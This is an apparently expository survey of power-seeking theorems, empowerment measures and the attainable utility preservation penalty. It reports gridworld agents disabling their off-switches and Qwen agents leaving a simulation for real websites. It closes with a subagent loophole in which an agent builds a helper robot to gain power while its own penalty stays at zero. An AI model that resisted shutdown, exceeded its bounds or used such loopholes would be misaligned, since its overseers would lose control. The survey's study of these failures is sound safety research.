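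The first answer is more plausible, and it preserves part of the original argument. Many goals that people might give an agent distinguish between events in the world but not between dreams. If so, it makes sense to count the outcomes in the hall separately and the dreams as one. But this is a judgement about which goals are likely, and the symmetry argument was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

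### From keeping options to taking over

Thorstad's other main complaint is that the theorems establish the wrong conclusion. Agents may not pursue something just because it is useful for many goals, and even if they do, they may be unwilling to sacrifice other things they value to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. To support a warning about catastrophe, one would have to show that agents are likely to seek so much power that humanity permanently loses control.

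Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents that care enough about the long run tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they say they haven't proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. Thorstad argues that a tendency to resist shutdown would make an agent harder to stop if it were already trying to disempower people, but doesn't show that the agent would try. An agent that considers shutdown the best outcome can shut itself down without contradicting any of the theorems.

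The philosopher Dmitri Gallow reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that if we assume little about the designers, we can expect agents to favour only preserving their options, preserving their current goals and leaving less to chance. Gallow doubts that a preference for keeping options open would lead an agent to disempower humans, since disempowering them could remove options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. He adds that wanting to keep options isn't the same as wanting to make them as secure as possible.

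Thorstad also finds it odd to model an agent as clever enough to defeat humanity while leaving out any ability to reason about whether it should. The extension to satisficers doesn't address this objection, because a satisficer still takes its values as given. But an agent could understand that an action is wrong and still take it. Thorstad accepts that someone could argue that advanced agents would lack moral motivation, but the theorems don't show that they would.

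Gallow has also objected that some definitions make it trivially true that power is useful. If power means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, nobody could have a reason to refuse it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* argues in response that even simple results of this kind are informative, because they imply that an agent may give something up or take a risk to gain power.

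Suppose an agent values four outcomes at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and will get one of them at random, which is worth 0.5 on average. It can instead try to gain complete control. If it succeeds, it gets the outcome worth 0.8, and if it fails, it gets the one worth 0.2. It will try as long as the risk of failure is below 50%. If success would instead bring incomplete control, with a 5% chance of the worst outcome, the limit on that risk falls only to about 47%.

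Predictions about power are therefore most reliable for agents that have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. A position from which an agent can bring about any outcome it likes is at least as good for it as any other, whatever its goal. The prediction is much weaker in today's world, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to that, and where seeking power is risky and can mean giving up a quiet private life.

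## Empowerment: power as information sent into the future

POWER can depend heavily on the goal distribution chosen to calculate it. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed a single measure that uses no goals and was meant to guide any organism. The paper notes that sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and money in a person's bank account all bring more options. Othello players use a similar rule of thumb when they count the moves open to them. But counting actions can mislead, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have several possible results. The paper therefore measures how much information an agent's actions can carry to its later observations.

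### Bits from actions to outcomes

Suppose someone can't see what an agent did but can see what happened afterwards. The *mutual information* between the actions and the observation is the average amount by which the observation reduces that person's uncertainty about the actions. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If the agent is equally likely to press either of two buttons and each lights a different lamp, seeing which lamp is lit provides one bit of information about which button the agent pressed. If both buttons light the same lamp, seeing it lit provides none.

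For action sequences $a$ and later observations $s$, the formula is

$$I(A;S) = \sum_{a,s} p(a)\,p(s \mid a)\, \log_2 \frac{p(s \mid a)}{p(s)}.$$

The fraction compares how likely an observation is after one particular sequence with how likely it is overall.

The result depends on $p(a)$, which says how often the agent performs each sequence. An agent that almost always presses the left button sends less than one bit, although it could send more. The *channel capacity*, a term from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, is the largest mutual information that any choice of $p(a)$ allows. *Empowerment* over $n$ steps is the capacity of the channel from the agent's next $n$ actions to what it observes at the end of them:

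$$\mathfrak{E}_n = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S_n).$$

In a deterministic world, the actions determine what the agent observes, so the mutual information equals the uncertainty about the observation. This uncertainty is greatest when all reachable observations are equally likely, in which case it equals the base-2 logarithm of their number.

In the locked room example, one outcome is inside the room and three are in the hall. We assume the agent observes only which outcome it ends up with, and gets the one in the room if it hasn't settled on one in time. If the door is usable, the agent can produce four different observations, so its empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If the door is sealed, it can produce only one, so its empowerment is $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits.

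| Outcomes within reach | POWER | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (door sealed) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 (door usable) | 0.8 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 3.17 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 6.63 |

Unlike POWER, empowerment gives an agent with no choice a score of zero. It also has no upper limit, because every doubling of the options adds one bit, whereas POWER levels off.

Chance also affects the two measures differently. The agent whose key breaks one time in three had a POWER of 0.7, exactly two thirds of the way from 0.5 to 0.8. Its empowerment is only 1.11 bits, which is less than two thirds of 2 bits (1.33), because when the agent ends up with the outcome in the room, the observation doesn't show whether it chose that outcome or broke the key on the way to another.

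### What the agent can tell apart

An agent's beliefs and perceptions affect its empowerment in several ways. The first is through its sensors, because empowerment counts only differences that the agent itself can perceive. Klyubin and his co-authors ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The result is the same if we look only at which page is showing, but it differs if we include the feeling in each hand. A neurosurgeon may know that you can make a particular neuron fire, but if you never perceive any effect of this, it adds nothing to your empowerment.

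With the door usable, the planner's empowerment would be 1 bit instead of 2 if it couldn't tell the three outcomes in the hall apart. A more sensitive sensor can also raise empowerment without giving the agent anything new to do. If the agent with the unreliable key could see the broken key in the lock, its empowerment would rise from 1.11 to 1.62 bits. It could reach the same outcomes with the same probabilities, but its sensor would show more clearly what it had tried.

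Klyubin and his co-authors tested how sensors and actions limit each other in a simulated grid with a signal source at its centre. An evolutionary search designed sensors for an agent that could take four steps. Ten cells from the source, the best sensor gave 4.32 bits of empowerment, the maximum for the 20 distinct readings they allowed. Twenty cells away in both directions, the best gave 2.81 bits, because four steps changed the signal too little. When they instead fixed a sensor with 16 readings and evolved the agent's moves, longer jumps raised empowerment to its 4-bit maximum everywhere they tested.

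They also point out that an agent living in total darkness would lose its eyes if evolution selected for empowerment and maintaining eyes used resources. An agent that could produce a flash and see it would keep both its eyes and the flash, even if the flash had no other use.

The person who calculates empowerment can also choose the sensor. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) represents the sensor as a matrix that selects which parts of the future state count. Like the goal distribution in POWER, the sensor helps determine which differences between outcomes affect the result. In Thorstad's Dreamland example, the three outcomes in the hall give 1.58 bits and nine distinguishable dreams give 3.17, but the dreams give zero bits if the sensor can't distinguish them. So empowerment still depends on a judgement about which differences matter, even though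 it leaves out goals.

### What the agent knows

The probabilities $p(s \mid a)$ come from a model of the world, and the agent's model may be wrong. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, therefore distinguish an agent's actual empowerment from the approximation it calculates. A planner that believes a sealed door will open would calculate 2 bits of empowerment when its actual empowerment is zero.

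Ignorance lowers an agent's empowerment even when the agent has made no mistake. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) distinguishes "objective" empowerment, which uses the true state of the world, from "subjective" empowerment, which uses only what the agent has learned from its sensors. With one try at a thousand codes, the planner has 2 bits of objective empowerment but only about 0.0016 bits of subjective empowerment. This gap resembles the one between true-dynamics power and belief-relative power. Knowing more about the starting situation never lowers empowerment on average, just as free information never lowers belief-relative power.

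*Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* reports that an agent's empowerment falls when it interacts with another agent whose behaviour it can't predict accurately. In the paper's simulations, agents that maximised their empowerment avoided collisions for this reason alone.

Under the original definition, the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions in advance. If the code is in a book on the shelf, the planner can fetch the book but can't base its keystrokes on what it reads, so its empowerment stays close to zero. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) traces a "closed-loop" version to work by Capdepuy in 2011. In this version, each action may depend on everything the agent has observed so far, so the planner's empowerment is already 2 bits before it opens the book. Because observations now influence actions too, this version replaces mutual information with *directed information*,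 which counts only the influence of actions on later observations.

### The agent whose next move is certain

Empowerment uses whichever distribution of actions sends the most information, even if the agent would never act that way. Suppose we use the agent's actual policy instead. The planner knows which outcome it wants, so it is certain to walk out and choose that one. An observer who knows this policy can already predict the planner's actions and learns nothing more about them from the result. The mutual information is therefore zero, and it would still be zero if the policy included flooding the building. A planner that picked one of the four outcomes at random would score 2 bits.

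This is another form of the problem of the never-surprised agent, whose own foresight kept its measured power from rising. Here, the score is zero if anyone can predict the agent. In both cases, the agent's effect on its surroundings doesn't change the score.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves the corresponding result for directed information. An agent with a deterministic policy for each goal generates no directed information once we know its goal. If we don't know the goal, the agent's behaviour can still reveal it. For example, if each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the planner's favourite, seeing where it settles gives us 2 bits of information, all about its goal.

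These bits don't show whether the agent got what it wanted. Ruiz-Serra and his co-authors describe a person with two possible goals and a control panel that achieves the intended goal 90% of the time and otherwise fails in the same way whichever goal was intended. The result carries 0.9 bits of information about the person's goal. If someone rewires the panel so that each choice produces the other goal's result, the result still carries 0.9 bits, although the person now never succeeds.

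Taking the maximum over action distributions avoids the zero score because the result doesn't depend on what the agent will actually do. Klyubin and colleagues (2008) compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. The planner has 2 bits of empowerment whether it is certain to leave, certain to stay or undecided.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a property of the connection between a body and its environment, which a particular controller may not fully use. A skilled planner and an unskilled one therefore have the same empowerment if they have the same body and information. The distribution over actions that achieves the maximum is also a poor guide to behaviour, because it usually requires the agent to act at random, and an agent pursuing a goal has little reason to do so.

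Taking the maximum also brings back the original difficulty. The planner has 2 bits both in the room and in the hall while the door stays open, so it gains nothing by leaving. A short horizon can make a gain appear. Suppose reaching any outcome in the hall takes four steps and we measure empowerment over three. The planner then has 0 bits in the room and 2 bits after its first step towards the hall. Empowerment now rises as the planner leaves, but only because the three-step horizon excludes outcomes that are four steps away.

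### Where empowerment and POWER disagree

In an appendix to their paper on power-seeking, Turner and colleagues describe cases in which they think empowerment measures power incorrectly. In one, a salesman chooses one of four towns to visit every odd-numbered day and must return to head office every even-numbered day. His empowerment is 2 bits over any odd number of days and 0 bits over any even number, so it has no limit as the horizon grows, whereas POWER approaches a limit as the discount factor approaches 1.

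Their other case concerns choices along the way. Suppose one restaurant offers two set menus, fish followed by cake or meat followed by fruit, and another lets diners combine either main course with either dessert. Each course has two possible results in either restaurant, so empowerment over one step or two is 1 bit in both. But only the second restaurant lets a diner choose the best main course and the best dessert independently. If the values of the four dishes are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the best available meal averages 0.62 per course in the first restaurant and 0.67 in the second.

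One reply to this objection is to measure empowerment over the whole sequence of observations instead of only the last one, which Klyubin and colleagues already allowed in 2005. The first restaurant then gives 1 bit for its two possible meals, and the second gives 2 bits for its four. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that such a change might deal with their cases, but still consider POWER better suited to Markov decision processes because it uses optimal value.

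The change helps less with the horizon, because the salesman's empowerment now grows by 2 bits with every trip, without limit. Dividing by the number of days would give a steady rate of 1 bit per day. But that rate would count a choice next week and a choice in fifty years equally, whereas POWER can use the agent's own discount factor.

Counting whole sequences also makes it easier for trivial choices to dominate the score. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare two ways a robot could assist a person who has one of four goals. It can give the person a board of seven switches that affect none of the goals, or let them achieve whichever goal they have. Over three steps, the board provides 9 bits, because the person can flip any switch or do nothing at each step. The useful option provides only 3.70 bits. POWER would not count the switches if no goal in its distribution depended on their positions,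 but it would count them if every state had an independent reward.

It is safer to infer empowerment from the ability to achieve goals than the other way around. Ruiz-Serra and his co-authors prove that if a person could reliably achieve any of many mutually exclusive goals, their empowerment must be high. They also generated 50,000 random situations in which every outcome was a possible goal, so no choice was trivial. They ranked these situations, in groups of 50, by empowerment and by a lower bound that increases with the person's ability to achieve goals. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation, so even in this favourable setting one measure can't simply replace the other.

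### Estimates for language model agents

A language model agent reads text, such as a web page, and chooses actions, such as clicks or commands. Nobody can list every page it might see, so calculating its channel capacity directly is impractical. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) instead estimates *effective empowerment*, the mutual information between the agent's present action and its state at a randomly chosen later time, given its present state and averaged over the states it visits. This measure uses the agent's own policy and does not maximise over possible action distributions.

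The estimator, EELMA, converts recorded observations and actions into lists of numbers that capture their meaning. It then learns to distinguish the observation that actually came later in a run from observations taken from other runs, scoring them once with the agent's action as input and once without. The average difference between the two scores estimates how much information the action gives about the future.

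They first tested EELMA on a small grid with boxes and on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also estimate the same quantity by counting. The two sets of estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. When they reworded the descriptions of the grid, counting treated each wording as a new state and had a typical error of 0.30 bits, compared with 0.05 bits for EELMA.

The estimates also followed performance in these games. When the agents weren't told to reason before acting, their effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the puzzle, and their rewards fell too. Effective empowerment also fell further below the channel capacity as the games became harder. Song and his co-authors take this widening gap as a sign that the agents were struggling, and the lower rewards support that reading. The gap alone wouldn't show it, because an agent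 pursuing one of a few goals never needs most of the capacity.

Results on more realistic tasks were mixed. The tests in WebArena, a set of simulated websites, used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B, which newer models have since overtaken. Empowerment and reward had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 in three of the four types of site, but showed no clear relation in the shopping tasks, where reasoning about prices may have been the harder part. Across all the WebArena results, the correlation was only 0.39. Qwen had high empowerment on the Reddit tasks but did badly at them, because in 40% of its runs it left the simulation for real websites. Empowerment is measured without reference to goals, so this behaviour still counts towards the score, though someone worried about an agent exceeding its bounds might want to know about it.

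On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, three sizes of Qwen model had empowerment scores of 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 in the airline tasks, in the same order as their rewards. In the retail tasks, where all three passed only 3–7% of the time, the order reversed. The smaller models invented many different invalid commands and received many different error messages, which the estimator counted as influence.

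All of these figures depend on the policy of the agent under test, including its prompt and memory, and on what EELMA has learned about which futures follow which actions. The agent's own model of the world affects them only through its behaviour. The figures also depend on the mix of tasks. In the grid, each run had a randomly chosen goal hidden from EELMA, so even a perfect navigator would take different actions from the same square in different runs. If every run had the same goal, a navigator that always made the same move from each square would score zero.

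This matters for a use that Song and his co-authors propose, detecting when an agent gains more access than its designers intended. They hid an administrator's username and password on a website and gave GPT-4o 182 tasks that required logging in, and it succeeded in 137. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, and invalid attempts −0.094. (True mutual information can't be negative, so the minus sign reflects an error in the approximation.) Most of the difference came from the password, and the difference for usernames alone wasn't statistically significant.

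Under this definition, however, a valid login scores above zero only if the agent might have typed something else from the same state. An agent that always entered the right password would score zero at that step, even though logging in gave it control of the site.

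## Penalising gains in power: attainable utility preservation

Song and his co-authors wanted to measure an agent's influence so that people could notice when it gained too much. Turner's earlier method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), builds a measure of ability into the agent's reward to give the agent a reason not to gain too much influence in the first place. The designers give the agent a task and one or more auxiliary goals, which it doesn't pursue. At each step, the agent loses some reward if its action changes how well it could achieve the auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing.

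*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes the setting as a game with several rounds. The designers specify a reward, the agent optimises it, and the designers correct any mistakes they notice. The correction comes too late if, for example, a factory robot has already broken expensive equipment. AUP is meant to keep the agent able to achieve the corrected goal, whatever that turns out to be.

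### One step of the calculation

The agent's reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Here $R$ is the task reward, $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing, $Q_i$ is the optimal action value for auxiliary goal $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The denominator corrects for the scale of the auxiliary rewards. Doubling them all would double the differences in the numerator without changing what the agent can do, but it would also double the denominator, leaving the ratio the same.

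Suppose we add a third action, waiting, to the five-cell strip. The agent's task is to reach the bottom, and its only auxiliary goal is to reach the top, each for a reward of 1. The table shows its options in cell 2, with $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Action in cell 2 | $Q$ for the auxiliary goal | Difference from waiting | Scaled difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Down | 0.729 | 0.081 | 0.10 |
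| Up | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalty for going down is 0.05. The next step, from cell 3 into the bottom, ends the run, so the agent can no longer reach the top. The scaled difference there is 1, so the agent receives $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. From cell 2, the plan is worth $-0.05 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.40$, and the agent carries it out. If $\lambda$ were above 0.9, the plan's value would be negative and the agent would stay where it was.

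An agent that doesn't know the action values in advance can learn them as it goes, using a separate prediction error for each auxiliary goal and for its own penalised reward. Turner and colleagues prove that the estimates converge.

The agent in the example knows the strip perfectly, so nothing on the way down surprises it. It still receives a penalty because the baseline is another action available at the same moment, not the agent's earlier position.

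The penalty also covers more than changes in power. Suppose we add reaching the bottom as a second auxiliary goal. Going down from cell 2 raises the action value for reaching the bottom by 0.09 and lowers the action value for reaching the top by 0.081, so the agent's average ability to achieve the two goals hardly changes. But the penalty adds the absolute values of the two changes, which gives 0.171. Turner notes in *Attainable Utility Preservation* that, before scaling, the average penalty over randomly drawn goals is at least as large as the expected change in power relative to inaction.

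### Choosing the comparison

Turner and colleagues consider three baselines. The simplest is the agent's starting state. With this baseline, the penalty includes changes the agent didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands, so the agent has a reason to stop them.

Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. Suppose a robot's task is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt that would otherwise destroy it. After the rescue, the robot keeps receiving a penalty for as long as the vase stays intact. It can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to end the penalty.

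The formula above uses the third baseline, *stepwise inaction*, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The rescued vase becomes part of the new status quo, so the agent incurs no penalty for leaving it alone. This baseline gives an odd result for an agent driving a car. Letting go of the wheel leads to a crash, so every movement that avoids one counts as a large change. Turner thinks the remedy is to choose a more suitable policy to represent inaction.

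The penalty covers increases in the robot's ability to achieve goals as well as decreases, even though nobody minds if a robot becomes better at the right task. A penalty on decreases alone wouldn't discourage the robot from hiding when its designers are about to switch it off, because hiding would increase its ability to achieve almost any goal, compared with being off.

Even a penalty that counts changes in both directions can miss most of an action's effect if it compares only one step ahead. Suppose the agent will be switched off unless it disables the switch within two steps, and its auxiliary goal is to stay on. If it waits one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so waiting and disabling the switch now have almost the same value for that goal. Turner and colleagues calculate that the penalty for disabling the switch at once is 1 before scaling, whereas a comparison with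 being off would give $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at $\gamma = 0.996$. The planner with the door code benefits in the same way, because it can still walk out after waiting a step.

They solve this by comparing longer stretches of time. The agent compares disabling the switch and then waiting several steps with waiting throughout. At the end, the agent is on if it disabled the switch and off if it only waited, so the penalty is large.

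### Five small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five *gridworlds*, small worlds made of square cells. The agent could move in four directions or do nothing, and had at most 20 steps. It received a reward of 1 for completing its task. The experimenters also subtracted 2 from its performance score if it caused a particular side effect, but the agent never saw this score.

They drew 30 auxiliary goals at random for each trial, with every state's reward between 0 and 1, and set $\gamma = 0.996$ and $\lambda = 0.67$. The learning agent trained for 6,000 episodes, exploring at random for the first 4,000. The table compares it with an ordinary learner without the penalty.

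| World | Side effect | Ordinary learner | AUP with one-step comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushes a crate into a corner for good | Causes it | Avoids it |
| Damage | Bumps into a human | Causes it | Avoids it |
| Correction | Disables its off-switch | Causes it | Causes it |
| Offset | Rescues a vase, then puts it back on the belt | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Interference | Stops a pallet on its way to a human | Avoids it | Avoids it |

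The last two worlds test for bad behaviour that a penalty might introduce. In Offset, an agent with the never-acted baseline did put the vase back.

In the Correction world, the agent can't complete its task without disabling the switch, so the best it can do is allow itself to be switched off. A version that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model and compared longer stretches of time avoided the side effect in all five worlds. When the experimenters penalised only decreases, the planning agent disabled the switch again.

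The agents did well with just five auxiliary goals, even though these were random and contained no information about crates or humans. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal is correlated with the ability to achieve others. Otherwise, they would have needed an enormous number of random goals before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects".

With a low discount factor, the auxiliary values depended heavily on the agent's immediate surroundings, so merely moving incurred a large penalty. With $\lambda$ above 1, the agent never completed the tasks that ended the episode, for the reason seen in the strip. The paper suggests starting with a high $\lambda$ and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

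These worlds have only a few dozen states, and the experimenters built one side effect into each. Correction is the only world that involves an agent keeping power against its designers' wishes, and the one-step method failed there.

### The Game of Life

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (NeurIPS 2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested attainable utility preservation in much larger worlds. They used SafeLife, a set of tasks based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. A small disturbance can spread unpredictably. The agent's task was to build grey patterns or remove red ones, and its reward ignored damage to green patterns. The side-effect score measured how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern typically added about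 4 to this score.

A random reward for each of billions of states would be impossible to learn. The experimenters instead let the agent wander for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress what the agent saw into a single number. They used that number as the reward for the only auxiliary goal. The agent spent a million steps learning the action values for this goal. It then trained on its task with the penalty for 3.9 million steps, while the penalty's weight rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. This version of the formula had no scaling term.

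The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm, PPO, without a penalty.

| Task | Reward compared with PPO | Side effects compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new yellow cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

A cruder method, which penalised every cell that differed from its starting state, did better than AUP on side effects in two of the three tasks without randomly appearing cells, but it earned less reward in all three. When yellow cells appeared at random, it usually earned no reward.

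Turner and colleagues were surprised that AUP sometimes raised the reward, and suggested that the penalty may have helped the agent learn. They were also surprised that more auxiliary goals made the results worse. In a separate set of runs on the first task, with different settings, PPO averaged a reward of 31.4 and a side-effect score of 4.25.

| Auxiliary goals | Reward | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|
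| 1 | 30.9 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 29.6 | 2.42 |
| 4 | 9.6 | 3.77 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 1.27 |

With four goals, the agent lost most of its reward and still caused nearly as much damage as PPO. With eight, it achieved almost nothing. This is the reverse of what happened in the gridworlds, and the paper doesn't explain why. Raising the final weight of the penalty from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the reward to 12.1, and at a weight of 5 the agent stopped moving.

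These experiments show that a penalty can reduce side effects without anyone listing them. They provide little evidence about gains in power, because SafeLife contains nobody for the agent to gain power over. In a 2021 note added to *Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner still expected the method to solve much of the side-effect problem for systems less capable than humans. He was less hopeful about effects far from the agent, which may not change its auxiliary values.

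*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses the same form of penalty to supervise language model agents. It replaces the action values with scores from any set of overseers, such as weaker models, and these scores need not measure power. It also adjusts $\lambda$ during use to keep the rate of bad outcomes near a chosen target.

### Holding the auxiliary goal steady

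In 2020, Turner considered how the method would work for an agent much more capable than its designers. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is survival, with a reward of 1 for each step the agent is switched on. The agent's ability to achieve this goal looks like a good measure of its power, because gathering resources or preventing shutdown would help it survive.

But a clever agent could separate the two by building a machine that watches its behaviour and steps in if it ever starts to pursue survival for its own sake, limiting it to the chance of survival it had at the beginning. The agent could then gain as much power as it liked for its real goal with zero penalty, because its attainable utility for survival would stay the same. Turner thought that random auxiliary goals had the same weakness, since an agent might build a device to hold their attainable utilities constant too.

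His solution was to use the agent's own goal as the auxiliary one. He had argued in a comment on *Towards a new impact measure* that an agent whose goal isn't malicious has a reason to harm people only if doing so makes it better able to achieve that goal. Penalising the agent for becoming better able to achieve its goal removes that reason, and the designers don't need to specify any human values. The agent also can't hold this measure steady while improving its prospects, because the measure is its ability to achieve its own goal.

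The new penalty is

$$\lambda\, \frac{|Q^*_R(s,a) - Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)|}{Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Turner then made three changes. He left the immediate reward out of the comparison, so that the agent would pay only for changing its future prospects and not for every reward it collected. He replaced the denominator with $V^*_R(s) - Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)$, the cost of waiting for one step. He worried that a very capable agent's optimal value would hardly change whatever it did, and the new denominator is small when the changes are small. Finally, he dropped the penalty for decreases, so that the agent could follow modest plans that used up opportunities. The result is

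$$\lambda\, \frac{\max\big(\mathbb{E}_{s' \mid a}[V^*_R(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \mid \varnothing}[V^*_R(s')],\, 0\big)}{V^*_R(s) - Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)}.$$

### A trivial prize and an enormous one

We can test these formulas on a simple case. The calculation is ours, not Turner's. Suppose the agent is walking towards a prize worth $r$, earns nothing before it gets there, and has nothing left to gain afterwards. Waiting for a step earns nothing and only delays the plan, so $Q^*_R(s,\varnothing) = \gamma V^*_R(s)$. The best action has the value $V^*_R(s)$. The first own-goal penalty, before we multiply by $\lambda$, is therefore

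$$\frac{V^*_R(s) - \gamma V^*_R(s)}{\gamma V^*_R(s)} = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma},$$

which is about 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The value of the prize has cancelled out, so the penalty is the same whether the prize is a paperclip or a planet.

The table gives the penalty for each version at $\gamma = 0.99$, again before multiplying by $\lambda$.

| Version | Step towards the prize | Step that collects it |
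|---|---|---|
| Own goal as auxiliary goal | 0.0101 | 0.0101 |
| Immediate reward left out | 0.0102 | 1.01 |
| Divided by the cost of waiting | 1.01 | 100 |
| Only increases penalised | 1.01 | 0 |

Turner's changes make the penalty on the approach about a hundred times larger, as he intended. The last change also removes an enormous penalty for collecting the prize. But none of the entries depends on $r$.

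Suppose the agent needs ten steps to approach the prize and another to collect it. Under the final version, its discounted penalties add up to about $9.7\lambda$, while the prize is worth $0.904r$ at the start. With $\lambda = 1$, the agent gives up a prize with $r = 10$ and pursues one with $r = 1{,}000$, though a designer would probably want it to pursue the smaller prize and give up the larger one.

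Turner tested the final version in the Correction gridworld. The agent disabled its off-switch only when $\lambda$ was 0.125 or less, whereas with the original one-step version it did so at any value up to 1. So the changes helped in this gridworld, which has only one prize of a fixed size.

### The objections of Shah and Krakovna

Turner summarised the idea behind the own-goal version as achieving a goal without becoming more able to achieve it. Shah replied that he didn't know what this meant. Optimising something means acting over time to increase it, which usually involves first getting into a better position to do so. The only exceptions are actions that bring an immediate reward, and an agent limited to those would be useless.

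Turner gave the example of a factory manager whose employer wants a lot of paperclips this month but forbids any increase in production capacity. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Shah answered that this makes sense only because the employer has named what is forbidden. Even then, he wasn't sure whether repairing a broken machine, making people work longer hours, or finding a source of steel that causes fewer defects would count as increasing capacity. Turner thought these were good questions but still felt the idea had some merit.

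Victoria Krakovna, who had developed a related method that penalises an agent for making states unreachable, objected that the agent's own reward is usually a poor guide to what people want. If it were a good guide, nobody would need the penalty. She argued that random goals at least have a decent chance of covering the outcomes that matter to people. Turner replied that the method is meant to stop the agent from gaining power, not to preserve human values directly. It rests on the conjecture that agents with the wrong goals cause catastrophes because they seek power.

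Shah pointed out that limiting the agent's ability to pursue its own goal protects people only if it also leaves them able to pursue theirs. He agreed that keeping the agent's power low would probably work, but doubted that the formula would keep it low unless the penalty was so strong that the agent did nothing.

Krakovna gave a case where the step fails. An AI that designs viruses in a laboratory lets one escape, and the resulting pandemic kills most people. The pandemic doesn't help the AI design more viruses, so the own-goal version doesn't penalise the AI for causing it, but does penalise the AI for reading biology textbooks. This seems to me a decisive objection to using the own-goal version as the only safeguard, although Turner could reply that this version addresses the danger he was most worried about. He thought that sufficiently intelligent systems would do most of their damage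 by seeking power, and that a system that people still controlled would avoid breaking vases to stay out of trouble.

She also suspected that, because the penalty opposes the task directly, the agent would either do nothing or simply maximise its reward, depending on $\lambda$. To check this with our example, suppose the agent can reach the prize worth 1,000 in eleven steps, or immediately take a prize worth 1 that ends the run. Taking the small prize brings it no closer to the large one and incurs no penalty under the final formula. The agent prefers the small prize if $\lambda$ is above about 94, so the designers could find a suitable value by starting with a high one and lowering it.

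Now suppose the small prize takes two steps, the first of which is also the first step towards the large prize. The penalty for that step is $1.01\lambda$, so the small prize is worth pursuing only if $\lambda$ is below about 1. But the agent pursues the large prize at any $\lambda$ below about 94 and does nothing above that, so no value of $\lambda$ makes it choose the small prize. Krakovna's suspicion is therefore right whenever a modest plan and an ambitious one begin the same way, as they often would if both required money or knowledge.

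She proposed a test in which the agent could put a strawberry on a plate, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. A good method should produce the first outcome. She also noted that nobody had tried the own-goal version outside the shutdown gridworld. Turner agreed that it needed much more testing and that his equations didn't work as well as he had hoped. He still thought they avoided some loopholes, and suggested that random goals or a different baseline might solve the remaining problems.

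### A helper outside the measure

Stuart Armstrong, who had designed earlier penalties of this kind, found that an agent can build another agent, a *subagent*, to gain power for it. This problem arises whether the penalty uses random goals or the agent's own.

In his example, a robot gets a reward when any robot presses a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain glowing squares, and a robot that steps on one can teleport anywhere from then on, which makes it very powerful in this world. The auxiliary goal is to reach a red button, which is impossible without teleporting. Moving closer to a glowing square makes the red button easier to reach, and moving away makes it harder, so the robot pays a penalty for either. If the penalty is large enough, the robot zigzags down the corridor and always stays two moves from the nearest square, so the method seems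 to work.

Suppose the robot can assemble a helper robot from parts lying nearby. The first robot stays two moves from a glowing square while it works, so its own ability to reach the red button never changes and the penalty is zero. Then it switches the helper on and does nothing for the rest of the run. Under stepwise inaction, doing nothing is the baseline, so the penalty stays zero whatever the helper does. The helper walks to the nearest glowing square, learns to teleport and presses the blue button.

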